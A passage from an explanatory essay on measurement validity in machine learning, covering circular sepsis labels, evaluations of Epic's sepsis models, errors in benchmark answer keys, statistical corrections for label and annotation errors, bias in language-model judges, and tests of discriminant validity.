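The first condition causes a different problem, because the measurements that produce the SOFA score are usually also inputs to the model. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) shows the effect on the simplest part of the score. The liver's points depend only on bilirubin, a waste product the liver normally clears from the blood. A patient gets 0 points for bilirubin up to 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, 1 point up to 1.9, 2 up to 5.9, 3 up to 11.9 and 4 above that.

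Hagmann and colleagues used data from 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany. They fitted a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds the curves up:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_k f_k(x_k)$$

Without bilirubin, the model's fit to the liver score from four other blood measurements was 26%, where 100% is a perfect fit. Adding bilirubin raised the fit to 100%. The bilirubin curve then changed in steps at the official thresholds and the curves for all the other inputs went flat, so the model had only recovered the definition of the score.

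A neural network with 43 inputs did much the same thing, though less visibly. It reached 97% accuracy on test data, but when the researchers withheld bilirubin at test time, the network predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the same as always guessing 0. A network trained without bilirubin from the start also reached only 76%, so removing a problematic input doesn't guarantee a useful model.

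For the full Sepsis-3 label, suspected infection raised the fit from 6% to 98%. Almost everyone in intensive care has some organ trouble, and only 522 of the 28,122 observations with an infection had a SOFA score below 2. Knowing that doctors suspected an infection was therefore nearly the same as knowing the label.

The researchers turned this into a test. One first looks for the smallest set of inputs that reproduces the labels almost perfectly, then adds the other inputs and checks whether their curves go flat. The test also works on a closed commercial model, using the model's predictions in place of the labels. But the test alone can't distinguish an input that defines the label from one that predicts it very well, so a team should also write out its label's formula and compare it with the list of inputs. The two are likely to overlap. Hagmann and colleagues cite a review of 22 sepsis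 prediction studies, all but one of which computed the labels from rules such as Sepsis-3.

An early-warning model can be circular even if it uses this morning's measurements to predict this evening's label. Riezler and Hagmann, in lecture slides on validity, explain that a patient's measurements tend to resemble their own recent past, especially if the dataset fills gaps by carrying the last value forward. If the laboratory measured bilirubin once, at 8 a.m., the label for 2 p.m. may depend on a number the model has already seen. Still, a model that can tell whose kidneys will fail by the evening has learned something useful. A fair test would compare it with a rule that assumes every measurement stays the same, and credit the model only for its improvement over that rule.

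The other remedy is to use labels that were not computed from the inputs. *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019) proposed using doctors' judgement, and *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues, 2022) reports on a year of collecting it. Every day at 2 p.m., a senior doctor in a surgical intensive care unit recorded a working diagnosis for each patient on a five-step scale that ended in septic shock. This produced 7,291 questionnaires. When pairs of doctors rated the same patients, their agreement on the diagnosis was excellent (alpha = 0.94).

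The doctors showed only slight agreement on whether they suspected an infection, which may be partly due to the wording. They ticked "suspected" on only 5.7% of the questionnaires that recorded septic shock, although they marked a site of infection on 96.9% of them. Some presumably took "suspected" to mean "not yet confirmed". The doctors had received no written instructions, and a written definition would probably have prevented this misunderstanding.

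The Sepsis-3 rules had a sensitivity of around 70% and a specificity of 92% when measured against the doctors' diagnoses. Their sensitivity was only about 55% for the onset of sepsis, which is what an early-warning model is supposed to predict. This doesn't prove that the doctors were right. They all worked in one unit. Their diagnoses also presumably influenced their antibiotic orders, so the fact that patients they diagnosed with sepsis got more antibiotics is weak support for the labels. Still, a model could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

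### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, far below what Epic had reported.

The labels explain part of the gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to matter to hospitals or patients. Billing codes are also a poor guide to when sepsis began, and judging a warning requires knowing that time.

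Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely causes of the poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics generally suspects an infection already, so an alert triggered by the order comes too late to help. The order is also half of the Sepsis-3 criterion for suspected infection, so the model can look accurate by using the order to predict that the label is about to appear.

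*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that tested this by discarding every prediction made after treatment had begun. The first model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The little skill it had seems to have come from data that reflected the doctors' actions.

### The second model in four health systems

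In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, in four American health systems, using Sepsis-3 labels. At each site they chose the threshold that caught 60% of the septic patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
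| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value per encounter | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Positive predictive value per prediction, 4 hours ahead | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Median number of predictions per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| Septic encounters excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second model did better at every site and every threshold than the first, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. It also seems to rely less on the doctors. Its AUROC dropped by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (another common step when doctors suspect sepsis).

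One worry is that the model was live during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help create the label that makes the alert correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in the rate of sepsis after the switch to the new model, which is reassuring, although the old model had been sending alerts before then. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the second model silently at another health system, where nobody saw the scores. They got an AUROC of 0.89, so live alerts probably don't account for most of the result. (Whether the alerts help patients is a separate question, which needs an experiment.)

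### Scoring stays or scoring predictions

The first two rows of the table treat an encounter as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If a patient becomes septic at the end of her third day in hospital, the model has already made 288 predictions. Her score might have crossed the threshold only once, on the first morning. Scoring by encounter, as Wong and colleagues did, would count her as a success because the model flagged her before she became septic. Scoring by prediction with a four-hour horizon would count that alert as a false alarm and all 16 predictions in the four hours before sepsis as misses.

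That is why the positive predictive value falls from 0.13–0.26 to 0.02–0.04. At the four-hour horizon, staff would have to deal with 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient about to become septic. Sensitivity at the same thresholds also falls, from 60% to 25–44%.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a larger gap in 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The second Epic model's AUROC was 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction. Per-stay evaluation gave about 6 false alerts for every true one, while per-prediction evaluation gave about 24.

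Tuttle and colleagues argue that scoring by stay is biased. For septic patients, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignores any earlier false alarm. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. Picking the right score therefore requires knowing how the stay ended, which no doctor knows at the time.

The length of the stay matters as well. If each prediction had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold by accident, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ predictions would be

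$$1 - 0.99^n$$

That comes to 10% for a typical MetroHealth patient, with 11 predictions, and 61% for a typical Michigan patient, with 93. Successive scores for one patient are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but a model still has fewer chances to be wrong during a short visit. In the Boston data, the median stay was under five hours for patients without sepsis and nearly a week for those with it. Tuttle and colleagues think this difference inflated the score.

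The bias can go the other way. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, applied a different sepsis model to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. When they used each patient's peak score and cut the records of non-septic patients to match the time septic patients had before onset, the AUROC went up. Without the cut, the non-septic patients presumably had more time to produce a high score by chance. In the same data, the AUROC was 0.67 when they counted every hourly prediction and 0.61 when they counted only one prediction, six hours before onset.

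The figure of 0.62 from Boston is not directly comparable with the per-prediction AUROCs in the four-system study, which ran from 0.75 to 0.86 at four hours. Tuttle and colleagues used the version of the model that Epic had not tuned to local records, and their labels used a simpler measure of organ dysfunction. They also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, which removed any gain from predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common. That gain would have been considerable, because 72% of the cases began in the first 12 hours.

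The right unit depends on how the hospital will use the score. If it wants a daily list of patients for a senior nurse to watch, the results per stay are a fair guide. If the software will page a doctor whenever the score is high, the results per prediction are much closer to what the doctor will experience. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours, which needs a separate test. In Boston, an eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced the later alerts that mattered.

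### Who is left out

The last row of the table concerns patients the study excluded. Epic advises against using the second model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of the septic encounters. The model caught 60% of the rest, or 42% of the original number. The same calculation gives 54% at Emory. The exclusion is defensible because a patient who is already septic on arrival may not need a prediction, but it means hospitals can't expect the software to catch 60% of all their sepsis cases.

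Easy cases can inflate a model's measured performance just as much. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of the 198,494 encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, and the second figure is the relevant one for a ward doctor.

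Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, on which the model had been trained, 0.94 for a definition based on the one Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 for the definition the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis nationally. The number of septic encounters ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. Scoring against several definitions is close to what Högberg and colleagues recommend, and it takes little work once the records are in place. A hospital that saw only one of these figures could easily mistake an effect of the definition for an effect of the model.

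### Errors in benchmark answer keys

These problems can also affect tests of AI systems in programming and mathematics, because even though a program either works or it doesn't, somebody still has to write the answer key.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems that uses automated tests to decide whether a system's solution is correct. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that at least 59.4% of these problems (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training, and a model that remembers the expected solution can pass a test that would reject a different but equally good one. OpenAI concluded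 that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

The audit examined cases where models failed, which is an efficient way to find tests that reject good answers. It would tend to miss tests that accept bad answers, since models pass those tests.

Epoch AI had similar trouble with its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) presents a corrected version, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50, so scores from before and after the update are not directly comparable.

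Errors like these matter more as models improve. If the answer key is wrong on 5 problems out of 100, a model that solves half of them will lose only two or three points to those errors, which are easy to miss among its 50 real mistakes. A model that solves 98 will be marked wrong on about seven, roughly five of them because of errors in the key. At that point the developers need to read the disagreements one by one, along with a sample of the agreements, because the model and the key can both be wrong in the same way.

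## Correct for errors in the labels and in the model's outputs

Even carefully made labels contain mistakes, and a team rarely has the resources to find them all. But if the team knows roughly how often the labels are wrong, it can work out how the mistakes have affected the model's score and sometimes correct for them. Similar algebra helps researchers correct for a model's errors when they use its outputs as data, for example to estimate how common something is.

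### What label errors do to a model's score

Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients are gravely ill. The hospital's risk model flags 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the others. The doctors who supply the labels recognise 90% of the ill patients and wrongly label 5% of the others as ill. Assume for now that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the doctors' mistakes among patients with the same true condition, which is called *conditional independence*. For example, the model flags 90% of the ill patients the doctors recognised and 90% of the ill patients they missed.

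| | Truly ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ill | 900 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Labelled ill and flagged | 810 | 45 | 855 |
| Labelled not ill | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Labelled not ill but flagged | 90 | 855 | 945 |

The hospital sees only the totals, so it would report a sensitivity of 855/1,350, or 63%, and a specificity of 7,705/8,650, or 89%. The model actually catches 90% of the ill patients. Its measured sensitivity is much lower because a third of the patients labelled ill are not ill, and each one the model correctly leaves unflagged counts as a miss.

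To get the general formula, let $\pi$ be the prevalence (the share of patients who are truly ill), $s_M$ and $c_M$ the model's sensitivity and specificity, and $s_L$ and $c_L$ those of the labels. Under conditional independence, a share $\pi s_L s_M$ of all patients are ill, labelled ill and flagged. Another $(1-\pi)(1-c_L)(1-c_M)$ are not ill but get both the label and the flag by mistake. Dividing the sum by the share labelled ill gives the apparent sensitivity, and the same reasoning gives the apparent specificity:

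$$s_{app} = \frac{\pi s_L s_M + (1-\pi)(1-c_L)(1-c_M)}{\pi s_L + (1-\pi)(1-c_L)}$$

$$c_{app} = \frac{\pi (1-s_L)(1-s_M) + (1-\pi)\, c_L c_M}{\pi (1-s_L) + (1-\pi)\, c_L}$$

*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives equivalent formulas in terms of patient counts. With the error rates above, the apparent sensitivity would be 86% if half the patients were ill, but 22% if 1% were. When a condition is rare, a few false positives among the labels can outnumber the real cases.

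Label errors can also flatter a model. Suppose a second model reproduces every label, mistakes included. It scores 100% on both measures, although 450 of its 1,350 flags are false. In truth it catches 90% of the ill patients, exactly as many as the first model. (It does raise fewer false alarms, so it is the better of the two, but not by anything like the margin between 63% and 100%.)

A model trained on the same kind of labels used to test it will often copy some of their errors. It can't learn a doctor's random slips, but if doctors regularly overlook sepsis in elderly patients, the model can learn to overlook it too, and the test will then count those misses as correct. This can greatly inflate measured accuracy even when the errors only partly coincide. In an invented example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that catches 80% of cases appears to catch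 96% because its results in sick patients have a correlation of 0.4 with those of the reference test.

Label errors can bias a comparison between two models even when both are scored against the same labels. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which the estimated difference between two tests was usually close to the true difference. The bias was strong only when one test shared its errors with the reference and the other did not. A hospital may face this bias if it compares a model trained on its own labels with one trained elsewhere.

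### Undoing the damage

The simplest correction is for prevalence, and it dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. If a test has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the share $p$ of people who test positive is made up of true and false positives:

$$p = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the prevalence gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

The hospital's doctors labelled 13.5% of patients ill, so the estimated prevalence is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 10%. The model flagged 18%, and correcting for its own error rates also gives 10%. The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. Because the formula divides by it, a weak test magnifies any mistake in the other numbers. Even with a decent test, a small mistake in the error rates matters. If the hospital believed its model's specificity was 92% instead of 90%, it would estimate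 the prevalence at 12.2%.

The same formula can also correct the estimate of the model's sensitivity. Under conditional independence, the labels have the same error rates among flagged patients as among everyone else, so the hospital can apply the correction to the 1,800 flagged patients alone. The doctors labelled 855 of them ill, so the corrected number of ill patients among them is (855 − 0.05 × 1,800)/0.85 = 900. Since 1,000 patients are ill in total, the corrected sensitivity is 90%, which matches the true value.

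Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested an equivalent correction in simulations and on clinical data. In one study of precancerous lesions in patients with HIV, the reference was a biopsy with about 74% sensitivity and 91% specificity. The correction raised the estimated sensitivity of a cell test from 65% to 89%, a difference that could change whether a clinic would use the test.

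In the simulations, the correction worked well when errors were independent but failed otherwise. It could also return impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease. At a prevalence of 1%, the average "corrected" sensitivity was in the trillions because the formula was dividing by a number close to zero. Small studies have milder versions of this problem. One of Sherwin's worked examples, with 110 patients, gives a corrected specificity of 100%, but the formula returns 101.5%.

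For the model that copies every label, the correction gives an impossible sensitivity of 151%, so the hospital would know that the independence assumption was wrong. If the model copied only some of the label errors, the correction might give a sensitivity that was wrong but believable.

These corrections require the labels' error rates. The best source is a random subsample relabelled by a better method, such as review by a panel of specialists with access to the full records. The hospital can then score the model directly on that subsample without assuming independence. But 500 patients picked at random would include only about 50 ill ones, too few for a precise estimate of sensitivity. To save effort, the panel can review more of the flagged patients, if the hospital records each patient's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. As with benchmark answer keys, the panel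 should also check some cases where the model and the label agree.

### When there is no better reference

When nobody can supply better labels, a *latent-class model* can treat the true condition as unobserved and estimate it from how several imperfect tests agree and disagree. This depends partly on having as many independent numbers in the data as there are unknowns. Two tests produce four combinations of results, but the shares must add up to one, so only three of them are independent. With five unknowns (the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities), many different answers would fit the data equally well. As *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes, the frequencies of annotators' answers need not reveal either their error rates or the true proportions. Three tests produce seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough, but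 only if the tests' errors are independent.

Each pair of tests that might share errors adds two more unknowns, so researchers have to make assumptions that reduce the number of other unknowns. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes a case in which patients took the same bowel cancer test twice and a later record showed whether they had cancer. The analysts assumed that the test was equally accurate both times, that cancer records contained no false positives, and that the records' errors were unrelated to the test's. Those assumptions are reasonable, but they rest on knowledge of the tests and could not have been derived from the data.

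With more tests, some checking is possible. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* applied the method to five tests for campylobacter, a gut infection, in 623 patient samples. Three of the tests used similar immune reactions, and the best-fitting model allowed their errors to be related. Under that model, bacterial culture, the usual reference, appeared to miss a fair number of infections. Studies that treated culture as correct would therefore have counted false positives against the newer tests when those tests had detected real infections.

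A latent class is whatever best explains the pattern of agreement among annotators, so if three doctors share a mistaken idea of sepsis, the model may well estimate that idea rather than sepsis itself. The same worry applies to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), which proposes a way to correct statistical analyses using three or more imperfect labels per item, from people or language models. The method allows for systematic errors, but any method without trusted labels has to assume something about how the annotators' errors are related. Three language models trained on much the same text are likely to share many errors.

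The other option is to assume less and accept a range. Suppose the hospital knows its labels' error rates but won't assume independence. Of the 1,350 patients labelled ill, 900 really are, and the model flagged 855 of the 1,350. The 495 it didn't flag could all be ill, so it flagged between 405 and 855 of the 900 ill patients. Another 100 ill patients were labelled not ill, and the model could have flagged any number of them. The sensitivity is then between 40.5% and 95.5%, and the specificity between 84.5% and 90.6%. Every extra ill patient among the flagged raises both figures, so the possible pairs lie on a line, as *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) notes for the general case.

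That range is too wide to be much use for the first model. For the copying model, the bounds shrink to single values, 90% and 95%, which are correct because a model whose flags match the labels exactly has the same error rates as the labels.

### Using a model's outputs as data

Researchers increasingly run a model over thousands of documents or images and analyse the results as though they were observations. Suppose they want to know what share of 10,000 online posts are hostile. A model flags 18.0% of them, with a standard error of only 0.4 points, but that small standard error would not reveal whether the model flags too many posts. The researchers also have 500 other posts, drawn at random from the same source and labelled by hand. Of these, 52 (10.4%) are hostile, and the model flags 92 (18.4%).

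*Prediction-powered inference* combines the two sets. Let $Y$ be the hand label, $f(X)$ the model's output and $\theta = \mathbb{E}[Y]$ the share the researchers want. It is always true that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) - Y]$$

The first term on the right is the model's average output, which the $N$ unlabelled posts estimate very precisely. The second is the model's average error, which the $n$ labelled posts can estimate. Subtracting one from the other gives

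$$\hat{\theta}_{PP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(f(X_i) - Y_i\right)$$

where $\tilde{X}_j$ are the unlabelled posts. Here that is 18.0 − (18.4 − 10.4), or 10.0%. The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, because the second term removes whatever error the first introduces. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, point out that survey statisticians have long used this as the "difference estimator". Their paper extends the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

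Being unbiased doesn't make it precise. The two terms come from separate samples, so their variances add up:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

Suppose the model flagged 47 of the 52 hostile posts. It then missed 5 hostile posts and wrongly flagged 45 harmless ones, so it was wrong on 50 of the 500. The variance of its errors is 50/500 − 0.08², or 0.0936, and the variance of its output on the unlabelled posts is 0.18 × 0.82, or 0.1476. The standard error of the corrected estimate is 1.42 points. The hand labels alone give 10.4% with a standard error of 1.37 points, so the researchers would have done slightly better to ignore the model. It makes nearly as many mistakes as there are hostile posts, so its average error is about as hard to estimate as the share of hostile posts itself.

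Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the model's outputs a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n\right)$$

The bars are averages over the labelled ($n$) or unlabelled ($N$) posts. A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the earlier formula. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, since the two averages in brackets have the same expected value. For a mean, the weight with the smallest variance is

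$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\sigma^2_f}$$

That is about 0.48 here, so the estimate becomes 10.4 + 0.48 × (18.0 − 18.4), or 10.2%, and its standard error falls to 1.07 points. The researchers would need about 800 labelled posts to get the same standard error from hand labels alone.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule for planning such a study. When unlabelled items are plentiful, the number of hand labels needed falls to about $1 - \rho^2$ times the usual number, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's output and the hand label. The model in the example has $\rho^2 = 0.40$, so it saves about 40% of the labelling. That is a useful saving, but annotators still have to do the other 60%. With a very small labelled sample, the researchers also can't estimate the best weight reliably, a problem that *No Free Lunch* (2025) examines.

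The guarantee holds only if the hand labels are a random sample from the same population and the model was not trained on them. Any mistakes in the labels also carry over into the result, because the method treats the labels as correct when it adjusts for the model's errors.

### Comparing groups

Researchers usually want to compare percentages, and the comparison can mislead them if the model's error rates differ between groups. Suppose they compare two communities with 10,000 posts each, and 10% of the posts in both are hostile. The model catches 90% of the hostile posts in both, but it wrongly flags 5% of the non-hostile posts in the first community and 7% in the second (specificities of 95% and 93%), perhaps because people in the second use more slang. It will flag 13.5% of all posts in the first and 15.3% in the second. That gap is more than three and a half standard errors, so the researchers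 would report a difference that doesn't exist, even though the model is over 90% accurate in each community.

Even if the error rates were equal, the observed gap would be the true gap multiplied by $J$. A model with a $J$ of 0.8 would shrink a real difference of five points to four, and the study might not detect it.

Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, handles comparisons and regressions of this kind. It replaces each item's label with a corrected value:

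$$\tilde{Y}_i = f(X_i) + \frac{R_i}{q_i}\left(Y_i - f(X_i)\right)$$

$R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and $q_i$ is the chance that the researchers pick the item for labelling. If they label one item in 20, each error they find stands for 20 errors, most of them in unlabelled items. A labelled post that is harmless but that the model flagged gets a corrected value of 1 − 20, or −19, which makes no sense for that post but averages out over the whole set. The researchers then run their regression on the corrected values. They can label some kinds of posts more often than others, as long as they know $q_i$ and it is never zero. In tests on 18 text-classification tasks, the method had low bias and its confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should.

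Free software exists for all of this. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists packages for Python and R.

### Wrong conclusions from language-model annotation

To measure how often annotation errors change a study's conclusion, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 language models label the texts in 37 social science annotation tasks, using several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, first with human labels and then with the models' labels.

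| Labels from | False effect found | Real effect missed | Real effect reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2, smallest version | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of the error rate where there was no effect and the error rate where there was one. Accurate labels lowered the risk, but not reliably. In one task, a model had an F1 score (a measure of agreement with the human labels) of 93%, and half the conclusions were still wrong. The risk also did not depend on how well the human annotators had agreed with each other.

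For 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result. Someone who wanted a particular result could therefore nearly always get it by choosing the right combination. Researchers should choose the model and prompt before they see any results, and report every combination they try.

In these figures, "no effect" meant that the human labels gave no significant result, so a hypothesis with a p-value of 0.049 counted as a real effect and one with 0.051 did not. Many of the errors were close to that threshold, where a fresh set of human-labelled texts might also have changed the result. The models are now old and newer ones may do better, but moving from the middle-sized to the largest Llama model lowered the risk by only five points, so it would be unwise to assume that the problem has gone away.

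Baumann and colleagues also found that mixing human and model labels without a correction left false effects in 30% to 38% of cases. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate was about 10%. Design-based supervised learning also reduced false effects, and a related method brought them down to the intended 5%, but these corrections increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone had the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

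That is surprising, since in theory a well-tuned correction should do at least as well as the human labels it uses. But the theory is about standard errors in large samples, while the study counted significant results, often with few labels. The comparison may also favour human labels a little, because in some of the smaller datasets 1,000 labels could be up to 70% of the data that defined the right answer. Researchers with a million documents and a strong model might see more benefit from the correction.

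The direction of the errors can depend on the model. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that some models were too lenient, which would make an online community look safer than it is, while others favoured neutral labels, which would make public opinion look less polarised. A team that switches models halfway through a project could reverse its finding without changing the analysis.

### Language models as judges

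Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers, and usually report the share of answers that the judge accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to these scores. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, a model that got everything wrong would still score 30%. A model that is right half the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so a true gap of 40 points would appear as 24.

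The correction needs some answers graded by both people and the judge, and it isn't always worth using. Suppose people grade 200 answers from the model that is right half the time, and the judge grades an unlimited number more. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected score has a margin of error of about nine points. The 200 human grades alone would give a margin of seven points. Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight would reduce the margin to about five and a half.

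The correction can become useless when the judge misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When a judge flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or negative, whatever the true defect rate.

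Rogan-Gladen is attractive because a developer could measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for many models. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. It can fail otherwise. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either model, but it accepts 20% of the first model's wrong answers and 40% of the second's, which are more fluent. The raw scores are 62% and 70%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 60% and 71%, so the correction widens the second model's false lead from 8 points to 11.

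Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this in practice with questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, barely better than chance. Sharing error rates between models can produce a confident estimate with the wrong sign, and in Fiedler's harder case it ranked the better model lower. Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model before sharing error rates. That requires human grades for every model, so the method saves a developer much less work than it seems to at first.

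## Test whether the model tracks something else

A model's score may match even accurate labels because it tracks something that usually accompanies the construct, such as a patient's age or the make of the scanner. To test for this, developers can check whether the score also predicts outcomes it shouldn't and which parts of the input affect it.

### Two traits and two methods

Suppose a language model reads patients' diaries and gives each patient one score for depression and another for anxiety. Clinicians then interview the same patients and rate both conditions. The correlations might look like this:

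| | Depression (model) | Anxiety (model) | Depression (clinician) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (model) | 0.75 | | |
| Depression (clinician) | 0.55 | 0.45 | |
| Anxiety (clinician) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

This is a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. The correlations between two measures of the same trait, 0.55 for depression and 0.50 for anxiety, are the evidence of convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires these correlations to be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. But the model's depression and anxiety scores correlate at 0.75, so its depression score is more closely related to its anxiety score than to the clinicians' assessment of depression.

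Depression and anxiety often occur together, but the clinicians' ratings of the two correlate at only 0.35. Much of the 0.75 therefore probably comes from the method, which a clinic could not have noticed from the 0.55 alone. The model may be scoring how gloomy the writing is, whatever the cause. The clinicians may also exaggerate the difference between the two conditions because they prefer to give each patient a single diagnosis.

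The matrix needs two measures of each trait, and developers often have only one measure of the trait they are worried about. The matrix also doesn't show whether a gap between two correlations is larger than chance would produce.

### Coston's falsification test

Coston proposes a test that works with a single record of the unwanted outcome. *Permissible proxies* are recorded outcomes that reasonably stand in for the construct. An *impermissible proxy* is an outcome the model should not be predicting, such as gender in admissions or anxiety in a test for depression. The procedure has five steps:

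1. Choose the proxies, and list every model to be tested, before seeing any results.
2. Set aside some data for calibration. For each outcome $Y$ separately, fit a curve that turns the model's score $s$ into a probability of that outcome, $\hat{p}_Y(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-(a_Y + b_Y s)})$.
3. On the remaining data, compute a loss for each person and each outcome. One common choice is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.
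4. Compare the losses. With one permissible proxy, subtract its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss for each person, and test whether the differences tend to be above zero. With several, rank each person's losses from lowest to highest and average the rank of the impermissible proxy. Then shuffle the losses within each person many times to find out how high that average could get by luck. With three permissible proxies, luck alone would give about 2.5.
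5. Tighten the significance threshold if there is more than one model or more than one impermissible proxy.

Some correlation with an impermissible proxy is normal even in a valid model because, for example, unequal schooling affects both race statistics and grades. A model therefore passes the test if it predicts the permissible outcomes significantly better than the impermissible one.

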